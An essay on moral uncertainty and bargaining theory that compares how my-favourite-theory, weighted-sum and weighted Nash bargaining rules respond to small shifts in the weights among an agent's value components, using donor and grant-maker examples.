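# How Sensitive Pluralistic Outcomes Are to Shifts in Bargaining Power Among Value Components

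## Several values in one agent, and what it means to reweight them

A single agent often has several values to act on. A donor may care about both poverty and animal suffering. A person may be unsure which moral theory is right and find two or three of them plausible. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government whose members know everything a carbon tax would do but still don't know whether to pass it, because they don't know how to weigh the interests of people alive now against those of people who will live later.

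Each of these values, theories or drives is a *value component*, a part of the agent with its own ranking of outcomes. The rankings conflict, but the agent can act only as a whole, so it needs a rule that combines them into one decision. Most such rules give each component a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts, and the weights sum to 1. In models that treat the decision as a negotiation, a component's weight is its bargaining power.

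Weights are seldom precise and they drift, so it matters how much the outcome depends on them. Suppose an agent has 100 units of money to divide between two causes, A and B. Component A favours cause A, component B favours cause B, and the weights move from 50/50 to 60/40. If the agent divides the money in proportion to the weights, 10 units move from cause B to cause A. If the agent follows whichever component has more weight, cause A gets all 100.

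Philosophers have discussed similar cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a donor, James, who is unsure how poverty relief trades off against animal welfare, and they note that many people in his position feel strongly inclined to split the money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor, Jane, with 60% confidence in a theory that favours deworming pills and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens. They propose a 60/40 split and point out that philanthropists already give away billions of dollars in roughly this way. But on the numbers they try, the most popular formal rule, which multiplies each component's utilities by its weight and adds them up, sends Jane's whole fortune to deworming, even though the facts about the charities are the same.

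### Payoffs and the options on the table

Comparing rules requires a utility function for each component, which gives every option a number, with higher numbers for options the component ranks higher. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, based these numbers on preferences over lotteries. Roughly, the component's best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. Any option in between gets its number from the gamble between best and worst that the component ranks equal to having that option for sure. If the gamble gives a 70% chance of the best, the option's utility is 0.7.

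The 1 and the 0 are arbitrary. If u is a good utility function for a component, then so is au + b for any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Such a scale, called an *interval scale*, has no natural zero or unit, but it preserves the ratio of one difference to another. Component A's utility for x units of money might be x or 5x + 200, since both represent the same ranking of lotteries. So "A gains 10 and B loses 10" doesn't mean that the gain and the loss are equal. An option's relative position between a component's own worst and best stays the same whichever numbers we choose. If utility rises linearly with money, 60 units put component A 60% of the way up its range.

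Some moral theories have too little structure for the bargaining model to represent. MacAskill and colleagues allow for two such kinds, theories that only rank options in order and theories that leave some pairs of options unranked. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt simply assume that every theory handles ordinary risk by expected utility, and admit that this is awkward.

With two components, we can represent each option by its utilities alone, as a point on a graph with component A's utility on one axis and component B's on the other. The points the agent can reach make up the *feasible set*. Spending x on cause A and the rest on cause B gives the point (x, 100 − x), so plans that spend all the money form a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). Plans that leave money unspent fall below the line. The line is the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options from which neither component can gain without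 the other losing.

Frontiers often bend outward, as in another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. A grant-maker called Abdullah is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Among Abdullah's options, cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both views. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 on the all-species view and 0 on the humans-only view. A project to wipe out a disease that mostly affects people, but also some animals, scores 15 and 9. The disease project bends the frontier outward because a coin toss between cash and leaflets would average 15 and 5, which is equal on the all-species view but worse on the humans-only view.

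These models count coin tosses as options, which makes the feasible set *convex*, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. A 60% chance of giving everything to cause A, with a 40% chance of giving everything to cause B, is plotted at (60, 40). A 60/40 split is plotted at the same point, so payoffs alone don't distinguish the two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that donors who like to split would be just as happy to let a weighted coin decide which cause gets everything, and I think most donors would agree with them.

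### Why bargaining, and why only as a metaphor

Economists study set-ups like this one, with two payoffs, a frontier and something to share, as bargaining problems, usually between people. This resemblance is the main case for modelling components as bargainers, since neither component can settle the matter alone and many agreements would leave both better off than a breakdown. Kaczmarek and colleagues take the idea furthest. They model each moral theory as an economic agent who owns a share of the donor's money equal to the donor's confidence in that theory, and who may spend the share or trade with it. They also find it more attractive to look for a good compromise between theories than for a good gamble on them. MacAskill and colleagues think the gamble is the better analogy, at least where the theories' scales are comparable. On their view, doubt about morality calls for the same treatment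 as doubt about the weather, which we don't handle by modelling the possibilities as bargainers.

Bargaining between moral theories is, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say, "only metaphorical." When two people haggle over a car, the seller keeps the car if the talks fail. No comparable fact settles what happens when two moral theories in one agent fail to agree, so whoever builds the model has to choose the *disagreement point*, meaning what each component gets if no bargain is struck. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose it by whether the resulting advice is satisfactory. That's reasonable, but it means that bargaining theory supplies less independent support for the advice than it might seem to.

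Bostrom (2009) sketched a model in which moral theories send delegates to an imaginary parliament, but described it as "a kind of metaphor" and a bit under-determined. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the sketch in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, but still had to choose a voting method, a way of setting motions, and a scale of decision, which could range from one dinner to a whole life.

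### What a component is, and what its weight measures

In the literature on moral uncertainty, each component is a moral theory, and its weight is the agent's *credence* in it, the probability the agent assigns to the theory being true. The weights sum to 1 because they are probabilities. *Choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory, replaces utility. A shift from 50/50 to 60/40 then means that the agent has learned something, such as a new argument.

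But a donor could be quite certain about ethics and simply value both poverty relief and animal welfare. The weight then works more like an exchange rate than a probability, and changing it means changing how much the donor cares about one relative to the other. The weights also depend on the units of each utility scale. If someone doubles all the numbers on component A's scale, the ratio of A's weight to B's has to halve for the weighted total to rank the options as before, so "60/40" means little until the scales are fixed. MacAskill and colleagues let their "theories" stand for single moral considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, but the agent in their book is unsure about the consideration rather than holding two values outright.

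Learned drives are messier. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that rewards have built up and that particular contexts activate. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led to the smile, like deciding to visit or telling a joke, gain strength. Udell and Noosphere89's encyclopedia entry on the theory describes the same process in artificial neural networks, where reinforcement makes a shard more likely to activate again on similar inputs.

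The obvious way to weight a drive is by how strongly it steers the decision, but that strength varies with the situation. Someone's two drives might be weighted 60/40 at a friend's table and 20/80 at work. Dividing each drive's strength by the total makes the weights sum to 1, but those weights apply only to one situation. A drive also may not rank lotteries consistently enough to have a utility function.

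These differences affect how an agent should respond to reweighting. If the weight is a credence, the evidence may justify a big jump in the outcome, but if a drive has gained strength from one lucky reward, the same jump looks more like a malfunction.

### Three things that can change

Reweighting can change what the agent does, what a component gets, and how good the result is overall. These three effects are less closely related than one might expect.

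If Abdullah switches from cash transfers to the disease project, the entire grant goes to a different applicant, but the humans-only payoff falls only from 10 to 9. A small reallocation can also cause a large loss. Suppose cause B is a clinic that needs 45 units to open. Under a proportional split, it gets 50 units at 50/50 weights and opens. At 60/40 it gets 40 units and can't open, so component B loses everything even though only 10 units have moved.

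Overall value is the weighted total of the payoffs. It requires a common scale, so we count a unit of payoff the same for both components. It also requires one fixed set of weights, normally the new ones, because otherwise the total could change even when the outcome did not. In the running example at 51/49, giving everything to cause A scores 51 and an even split scores 50. An agent who starts from the even split and follows the weighted total will therefore raise overall value by 1 by moving 50 units of money and taking component B from the middle of its range to the bottom.

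A component's *response* is how much its payoff changes for a given change in its weight. The response is *modest* if a ten-point change in weight moves the payoff by about ten percent of the component's own range or less, and likewise for changes of other sizes. An outcome is *winner-take-all* if it is best for one component and leaves the others at or near the bottom of their ranges. A rule can produce winner-take-all outcomes and still hardly respond to the weights, because the term describes the payoffs in a single outcome, not how they change when the weights do.

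### My favourite theory

The simplest rule of that sort is *my favourite theory*, which follows the component with the largest weight and ignores the rest. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, observes that many people already live this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to do what the theory prescribes. In the running example, the rule gives all 100 units to cause A at 70/30, 60/40 and 51/49, and all 100 to cause B at 49/51. A shift in weights has no effect unless it changes which component has the largest weight, in which case all 100 units move.

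The rule's one real advantage is that nobody has to compare one theory's units with another's. Its best-known weakness is that the verdict depends on how the agent counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If this person divides the 90% equally among ten varieties of utilitarianism, each variety has only 9%, and the rule selects egoism. The agent may then have to do something they are 90% sure is wrong, even though they are 90% sure that an available alternative is fine.

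MacAskill and colleagues give a version that fits the running example exactly. An agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, then notices that the 60% covers two slightly different utilitarian views at 30% each. If the view with the highest credence decides where all 100 units go, they would all move from cause A to cause B, even though the difference between the two utilitarian views has no bearing on either cause. A proportional split would not change, because the two views together would still send 60 units to cause A.

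Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, replied that two theories count as versions of one if the agent is certain never to face a choice where they prescribe different things. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this splits theories far too finely. Someone might be almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, but unsure how much more. That person could have 98 prioritarian theories at 1% each and utilitarianism at 2%, and the rule would then follow utilitarianism even where all 98 agree on a different option. Gustafsson responds that anyone who thinks the 98 belong together must already have a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, which the rule could then use. If the objection relies instead on the idea of doing whatever is most likely to be right, he thinks that idea has its own problems. This response is reasonable,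 but the rule still needs a grouping principle that nobody has supplied.

A different problem, which arises from small shifts in weight, changed Gustafsson's mind. An agent starts with credences of 50/50 and knows that a new argument is about to move them to 60/40 in favour of one theory or the other. The agent will then choose between an option worth 5 on the leading theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent always takes the first option. But at the start, each theory has only a 60% chance of coming out ahead even if it is true. The expected value of this plan on either theory is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always playing safe is worth 4. The plan is worse on both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing their scales. Gustafsson shows that this happens for any shift under 25 points. The shortfall grows as the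 shift gets smaller, from 0.6 for a ten-point shift to 0.96 for a one-point shift.

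## Adding up weighted values: when a small shift flips the outcome

My Favourite Theory ignores how much is at stake for each component. Suppose an agent has 51% credence in a theory on which an act is right by a small margin, and 49% in a theory on which the same act is gravely wrong. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent should go ahead. MacAskill and colleagues think that would be reckless, and they want a rule that trades off credence against stakes.

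The weighted-sum rule makes that trade by picking the option with the largest weighted total. With two components, where w is component A's weight, the total is

w × u_A + (1 − w) × u_B

Under moral uncertainty, philosophers call the rule *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, or MEC. If the risky act gains 1 on the likelier theory and loses 20 on the other, its total is 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 20, or about −9.3, and the agent refrains. (This assumes that the two theories' scores are already on one scale.)

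A small change in the weights makes only a small change in each option's total, but it can make a large change in the outcome. The agent chooses the option with the largest total, so when two very different options have nearly equal totals, a small shift in the weights can switch its choice from one to the other.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Probably the best argument for adding comes from an economist's work on how to combine the interests of different people. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that anyone who ranks risky options in a certain consistent way must in effect be adding up utilities. The mathematics works just as well if we read "component" for "person". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version that needs very little algebra. It assumes that each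 person's ranking of prospects, and the overall ranking too, satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then mixing the same chance of Z into both doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

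It also assumes a Pareto principle. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. These assumptions imply that the overall ranking always matches a weighted total of the individual utilities.

The proof uses two people, Ann and Bob, and three kinds of fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least, so we can set the value of "coconuts for both" at zero. The proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good. The value of "apple for Ann,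 strawberry for Bob" must therefore equal the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". When only Ann's fruit varies, the overall ranking has to follow Ann's, so an apple for Ann adds her utility for apples times a constant, which is her weight. Bob's weight is the corresponding constant for strawberries.

The theorem does not determine the size of the weights, so an agent who counts component A a thousand times as heavily as component B still satisfies every axiom. The proof also does not tie the weights to credences, so MEC needs a separate argument for using credences as weights. Harsanyi's 1955 version allows negative weights because it uses a weaker Pareto principle that covers only cases where everyone is indifferent.

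Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also point out that Harsanyi's proof relied on the unstated assumption that any outcome for one person can occur alongside any outcome for another. Without it, more than one set of weights may fit the same ranking. For example, if the donor with 100 units always spends all the money, cause B loses whatever cause A gains. Weights of 51/49 and 99/1 then rank every plan, and every gamble between plans, in the same order.

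Harsanyi's theorem applies only to agents who already satisfy the axioms. *A fungibility theorem*, a blog post that builds on a result of Stuart Armstrong's, drops this requirement. If an agent can randomise between policies, then every policy on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of the agent's values, with no negative weights. The post overstates the case when it treats this as a good reason not to split charitable donations. The donor's 60/40 split is on the Pareto frontier, and at weights of 50/50 it maximises the weighted sum, tied with every other way of spending all the money. A commenter objected that an agent who always picks Pareto-optimal options may need different weights for different sets of options, so no single weighted sum reproduces the agent's choices. One reply was that such an agent does worse in expectation across all the sets it might face.

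### Straight frontiers and the break-even weight

If x units go to cause A and the rest to cause B, the weighted total is wx + (1 − w)(100 − x). Moving one unit from cause B to cause A changes the total by 2w − 1. This change is positive when w is above 0.5, so cause A gets everything, and negative when w is below 0.5, so cause B gets everything. At exactly 0.5, every split gives the same total. The weight at which the outcome flips is the *break-even weight*.

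"Torn Up", the case of the donor Jane in Kaczmarek and colleagues, works the same way. They suppose that each theory rates its own charity five times as choiceworthy per dollar as the other one. If d per cent of Jane's money goes to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, choiceworthiness is 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on the deworming theory, and d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d on the soup-kitchen theory. With 60/40 credences the expected choiceworthiness is

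0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Every percentage point that moves to deworming adds 0.8, so Jane should move all of them. That scores 340, compared with 308 for a 60/40 split and 260 for giving everything to soup kitchens. For any credence p in the deworming theory, each point moved adds 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4. This is 0.08 at 51%, zero at 50% and −0.08 at 49%. Lowering Jane's credence from 51% to 49% therefore moves her whole fortune to soup kitchens, although raising it from 51% to 99% wouldn't change her allocation.

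Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the all-or-nothing result as an artefact of their simple assumptions. The 50% break-even point certainly depends on those assumptions. Suppose the soup-kitchen theory rated its own charity ten times as choiceworthy as deworming instead of five. Its score would be 1000 − 9d, the slope would be 13p − 9, and the break-even credence would rise to about 69%. Jane, still 60% confident in the deworming theory, would have to give everything to soup kitchens. So an agent can't tell from the weights alone how close it is to a flip, because the break-even weight depends on the stakes.

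### Kinks, and how good a compromise has to be

The grant-maker Abdullah has a strong compromise option, the disease project. If the all-species view has weight w and the scores share a scale, the weighted totals are 10 for cash transfers, 20w for the vegan leaflets, and 15w + 9(1 − w), or 9 + 6w, for the disease project. Cash transfers win when w is below about 17%, the leaflets win when w is above about 64%, and the disease project wins in between.

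Abdullah can therefore move from 50/50 to 60/40 without changing the grant. At 65/35, the whole grant goes to the leaflets, and the humans-only payoff drops from 9 to 0. On the graph of payoffs, the disease project sits at a corner, or *kink*, of the frontier. An agent at a kink doesn't respond to reweighting until the weights reach a threshold, and then the choice jumps.

The better the compromise, the wider the range of weights over which the agent stays at the kink. Suppose each of two extreme options scores 1 for one component and 0 for the other, and a compromise scores c for both. The compromise's weighted total is c whatever the weights are, so it wins as long as neither weight exceeds c. If c is 0.6, it wins for weights between 40% and 60%. If c is 0.99, it wins for weights between 1% and 99%.

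MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which only a large shift in credence changes the outcome. Rebecca is evenly torn between the view that a good life consists in pleasure and the view that it consists in self-realisation. She can choose a decadent life, a life of seclusion and study, or a middle path with one fewer cocktail on the beach than the decadent life and one fewer morning of contemplation than the studious one. The weighted-sum rule favours the middle path, and would continue to favour it until Rebecca was almost certain of one view.

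Newberry and Ord are less impressed with how MEC handles compromises. They draw a diagram with two options, each highly choiceworthy on one theory and "barely conscionable" on the other, and a shaded region of compromises between them. Under MEC, points with equal totals lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the credences and on how the theories' scales compare. To find MEC's choice, we start with the line beyond all the options and slide it inwards until it touches one. If a compromise lies below the line that joins the two extremes, the sliding line always touches an extreme first. If the compromise lies above, they say, the sliding line touches it first only for a narrow range of slopes.

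That is true of compromises that are only slightly better than the average of the extremes, such as the one with c at 0.6. For Rebecca's middle path, the range of slopes is very wide. So the argument shows that MEC passes over mediocre compromises, which is a weaker objection than saying it can't compromise.

### Frontiers that bend inward

Now let c be 0.4. No other option on the list is better for both components, so the compromise is on the frontier, but the frontier bends inward there. At any weights, the compromise totals 0.4 and the better of the two extremes totals at least 0.5, so the rule never selects the compromise. The choice flips from one extreme to the other at 50/50, just as on a straight frontier. Frontiers like this are common where half-measures achieve little, for example where two clinics each need most of the budget before they can open.

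Engineers face the same difficulty when a design has several objectives. One standard method is to optimise a weighted sum many times with different weights, to try to trace the whole Pareto frontier. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain geometrically why this reaches every part of the frontier only if the curve is convex. (They minimise their objectives, so their convex curve corresponds to an outward bend here.) Specialists call the parts that no weighted sum can reach "non-supported". Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, treats access to those parts as one consideration in choosing a formula.

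Newberry and Ord see a moral parliament's ability to choose compromises below the line as a point in its favour. But if the agent can toss a coin to choose between the two extremes, each component has an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.4 from the compromise. Delegates for every theory that handles risk by expected utility would then vote for the coin toss. The compromise has an advantage only for an agent who minds that the toss leaves one component with nothing.

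### Smooth curves and diminishing returns

Suppose each component's utility is the square root of the share of the money that its cause receives, so the first money does more good than later money. Half the money gives a component 0.71 of its maximum utility, and a quarter of the money for certain is worth as much to it as a coin toss between everything and nothing. The squared utilities equal the two shares, which sum to 1, so the frontier is a quarter circle, u_A² + u_B² = 1.

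At weights of 50/50, the best point on the curve is (0.71, 0.71). At 60/40, the agent will take up to 1.5 units of utility from component B for each unit that component A gains. Along the circle, each extra unit for component A takes u_A/u_B units from component B. This ratio starts at 1 and rises as component A's payoff grows, and the agent moves along the curve until it reaches 1.5, at (0.83, 0.55). Cause A's funding rises from 50 units to 69. Component B loses about 15% of its range, which is slightly more than a modest response, but keeps over half of its maximum.

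The rate at which returns diminish matters a great deal. The table shows how many of 100 units the weighted-sum rule allots to cause A under four assumptions about how each component's utility rises with money.

| Weights A/B | Constant returns | Nearly constant (power 0.9) | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/60 | 0 | 2 | 31 | 40 |
| 49/51 | 0 | 40 | 48 | 49 |
| 50/50 | any split | 50 | 50 | 50 |
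| 51/49 | 100 | 60 | 52 | 51 |
| 60/40 | 100 | 98 | 69 | 60 |
| 90/10 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 |

Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of the money adds the same amount of utility, the rule gives exactly the proportional split. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention this possibility when they say MEC supports proportional giving only by coincidence, for instance when returns diminish at exactly the right rate.

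Under nearly constant returns, the choice changes continuously but almost as abruptly as a flip, since almost all the money moves as the weights go from 40/60 to 60/40. Das and Dennis also describe how evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced points, because each weight picks out the part of the frontier with a matching slope. On an almost straight frontier the slope barely changes, so a small change in the weights moves the choice a long way.

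Most individual donors probably face nearly constant returns. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume constant returns in another of their cases, because Jane's wealth is small next to what the world already spends on the causes she is considering. A foundation with billions to give could exhaust a cause's best opportunities, and under the same rule it would then spread its money across causes.

### Is the flip a mistake?

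Defenders of the weighted sum can appeal to the independence axiom. Suppose an agent on a straight frontier strictly prefers a 60/40 split to giving everything to either cause. For each component, the split is as good as a 60/40 lottery over which cause gets everything. By the Pareto principle, the agent must then be indifferent between the lottery and the split, and so prefer the lottery to both of its possible outcomes. But under independence, a lottery can't be better than its best possible outcome. An agent with this preference must therefore give up either independence or the Pareto principle for gambles.

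Some people give up the independence axiom. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond, who in 1967 objected to applying it to social choices. If Ann and Bob both need the only dose of a drug, tossing a coin may be better than handing it to either of them, because the toss gives each a fair chance. That seems a good reason when people are involved, but it's harder to see who would have a complaint when the choice goes against a moral theory in which the agent has 40% credence.

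MacAskill and colleagues add the case of Sophie, who is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to settle that before deciding whether to eat chicken. Likewise, if Jane's doubt were about which charity's programme worked, and returns were constant, many people would accept that she should choose the charity with the higher expected benefit. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that factual gambles have a common measure, such as dollars won at a casino, but moral theories may not. If they're right, the problem is adding the scores at all, and an extreme result is no worse than any other sum.

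Newberry and Ord favour the parliament, but they accept that one reason to favour MEC is the need to make transitive choices and to avoid sequences of choices that every theory considers worse than an alternative. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare a version of MEC with a bargaining model and leave open which is better.

The analogy with factual doubt doesn't always favour extremes, though. MacAskill and colleagues are open to the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which violates independence and lets a cautious agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. If that theory is right for factual risk, they would apply it to moral risk too. Suppose Jane is cautious enough to count a probability p of the better result as only p². Then her best choice in Torn Up at 60/40 is an even split, which scores 300 on both theories. She would keep splitting evenly until her credence in the deworming theory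 passed about 71%, and then give everything to deworming.

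## Nash bargaining: weights as exponents

A weighted sum gives Jane a 60/40 split only if returns happen to diminish at the right rate. A rule that multiplies payoffs instead of adding them gives her that split even when returns are constant. The rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem*, where Nash asked what two rational people would agree to if several deals would leave both better off. He measured each payoff as a gain over the disagreement point and looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

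- Pareto optimality: the outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of either utility scale doesn't change the choice.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the two players swap places, they get equal payoffs.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options drop out but the chosen one remains, it's still the choice.

Only one rule satisfies all four of Nash's axioms. It picks the option with the largest product of gains, (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B), where d_A and d_B are the payoffs at the disagreement point.

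The proof starts by rescaling each player's payoffs so that the disagreement point is at (0, 0) and the option with the largest product is at (1, 1). Every available option then lies on or below the line u_A + u_B = 2, because if one lay above it, a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1. We can therefore enclose the options in a square that has one side on that line and treats the players symmetrically. If every point in the square were available, (1, 1) would be the solution by symmetry and Pareto optimality. Removing the extra points leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence it is also the solution to the original problem.

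Most of the criticism concerns the independence condition. Suppose the options are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The middle one has the largest product, so the rule picks it. If (1, 0) is removed, component A's highest available payoff falls from 1 to 0.7. The rule still picks (0.7, 0.7), so A now gets its highest available payoff while B gets less than its highest. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes the economist William Thomson, who asked why the compromise shouldn't move against a player when most of the lost options favoured that player. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this complaint has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. Several rival bargaining rules keep Nash's other conditions and replace this one.

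### Where the exponents come from

Symmetry leaves no room for unequal weights, so the weighted version drops it. If w is component A's weight, the *weighted Nash solution* is the option that maximises

(u_A − d_A)^w × (u_B − d_B)^(1 − w)

Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, arrived at a product of this kind by studying bargainers who don't know exactly whom they are facing. Each exponent is the probability that one player assigns to the other being of a given type. This is probably the closest bargaining theory comes to using a credence as a weight.

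Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that the rules satisfying all of Nash's conditions except symmetry are the weighted products, and that these also arise from the symmetric rule when there are several copies of each player. For example, weights of 60/40 correspond to three copies of A bargaining with two copies of B. With disagreement at zero, the symmetric rule for these five players maximises u_A³ × u_B², which is equivalent to maximising its fifth root, u_A^0.6 × u_B^0.4. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, calls the number of copies a player's "clout".

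This reading explains why the weighted product avoids the counting problem in My Favourite Theory. If an agent splits a 60% credence in utilitarianism equally between two versions that agree about the options at hand, the formula contains u^0.3 × u^0.3, which equals the original u^0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence.

Economists often interpret the exponents as patience. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) includes a model in which two players take turns proposing a deal, and each refusal causes a delay. The proposer offers just enough that the other player gains nothing by refusing and making a counter-offer, so a player who minds delay more will settle for less. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the result approaches a weighted Nash solution.

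Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, work out the shares when players divide a fixed sum and value each unit of it equally. Each player's weight is inversely proportional to that player's discount rate. If A discounts the future at 4% a year and B at 6%, A gets 60% of the sum. They warn against relying too heavily on this interpretation, because the same attitudes to delay fit more than one pair of utility functions, and a suitable pair gives the unweighted Nash solution. If the players agree mainly because they fear the talks will collapse, rather than because they are impatient, the weights become equal.

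Without a way to set the weights, the rule has almost no content, because some choice of weights will make the product select any given point on the frontier. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, call the weighted solution "meaningless" without some mechanism that assigns the weights. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, similarly observe that Kalai's conditions describe a whole class of solutions without determining which one to use. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan propose a mechanism from the psychology of perception, in which each player tolerates changes smaller than a fixed fraction of what is at stake. When both fractions are small, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution that gives more weight to the player with the smaller fraction.

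None of these mechanisms suits moral theories very well. It would be odd to give a theory less weight because it discounts the future more or treats small losses as tolerable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the agent's credences as the exponents, which is a natural choice, but the bargaining models don't provide an independent argument for it.

### Why 60/40 gives 60/40

Return to the donor with 100 units, constant returns and a disagreement point where both components get zero. If cause A gets x units, the payoffs are x and 100 − x. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising its logarithm,

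w log x + (1 − w) log(100 − x)

Moving a small amount of money to cause A raises the first term at a rate of w/x and lowers the second at a rate of (1 − w)/(100 − x). The two rates are equal when x = 100w, so weights of 51/49 split the money 51/49 and weights of 60/40 split it 60/40. A one-point shift in weight always moves one unit of money, whereas the weighted sum moves all 100 units when the weights cross 50/50 and none otherwise.

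In their Proposition 1, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the Nash solution gives each theory the same expected payoff as a "random dictator" procedure, which picks a theory with probability equal to the agent's credence in it and does whatever that theory recommends. The result holds for any two options on which the theories disagree and any lotteries between them, provided the disagreement point combines each theory's worst payoff.

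Without the symmetry condition, we have to specify how the rule divides a straight frontier. If it divides one such frontier 60/40, Nash's other conditions determine its choice everywhere else, by the same stretching and shrinking as in his proof. So a weight of 0.6 just means a 60% share of a straight frontier. The substantive assumption is that a theory with 60% credence should have that share.

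The proportional split doesn't depend on how much each theory has at stake. In Torn Up, where d is the percentage of Jane's money that goes to deworming, the two theories' gains over their worst allocations are 4d and 4(100 − d). With credences of 60% in the deworming theory and 40% in the soup-kitchen theory as exponents, the product of the gains is largest when d is 60. If soup kitchens are instead ten times as choiceworthy as deworming on the soup-kitchen theory, that theory's gain becomes 9(100 − d). This multiplies every plan's product by the same factor, so Jane still gives 60% to deworming. Under the weighted sum, the same change means Jane gives all her money to soup kitchens.

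Curvature also makes less difference. Suppose an agent has 60/40 weights and each component's utility is the square root of the money its cause receives. Taking the logarithm of the product halves both terms, so the best split is still 60/40. The same is true for any other power of money. The weighted sum gave cause A 100 units under constant returns, 98 under nearly constant returns and 69 under the square root, while the product gives it 60 in all three cases.

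Ignoring stakes looks worse in other examples. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it's on a par with cannibalism. This person would only slightly prefer the meat even if it were permissible, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think abstaining might well be appropriate. But if eating meat and abstaining are the only options, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst payoff, maximizing the product gives a lottery with a 60% chance of eating meat. They point out that with more options, this method can take some account of stakes, because it can favour an option close to best on both theories.

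### When there is a good compromise

Their Example 4 uses the same three options as before, (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and all lotteries between them, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point. They report that the weighted Nash solution is the compromise, (0.7, 0.7), for any weight on component A between 0.3 and 0.7.

The weighted sum selects the compromise over the same range. Once A's weight w passes 0.7, the weighted sum jumps to (1, 0), while the product moves gradually along the line from (0.7, 0.7) to (1, 0). On that line, component B loses 7/3 of a unit for every unit that A gains, so the points have the form (x, 7/3 × (1 − x)), and the product is largest at x = w.

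| Weight on A | Weighted sum: payoffs to A, B | Weighted Nash: payoffs to A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| 0.69 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| 0.71 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 1, 0 | 0.80, 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 1, 0 | 0.90, 0.23 |

The point (0.8, 0.47) is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of A's favourite option. The outcome changes gradually with the weights, but the change can be large. Once A's weight passes 0.7, component B loses about 23% of its range with each further increase of 0.1.

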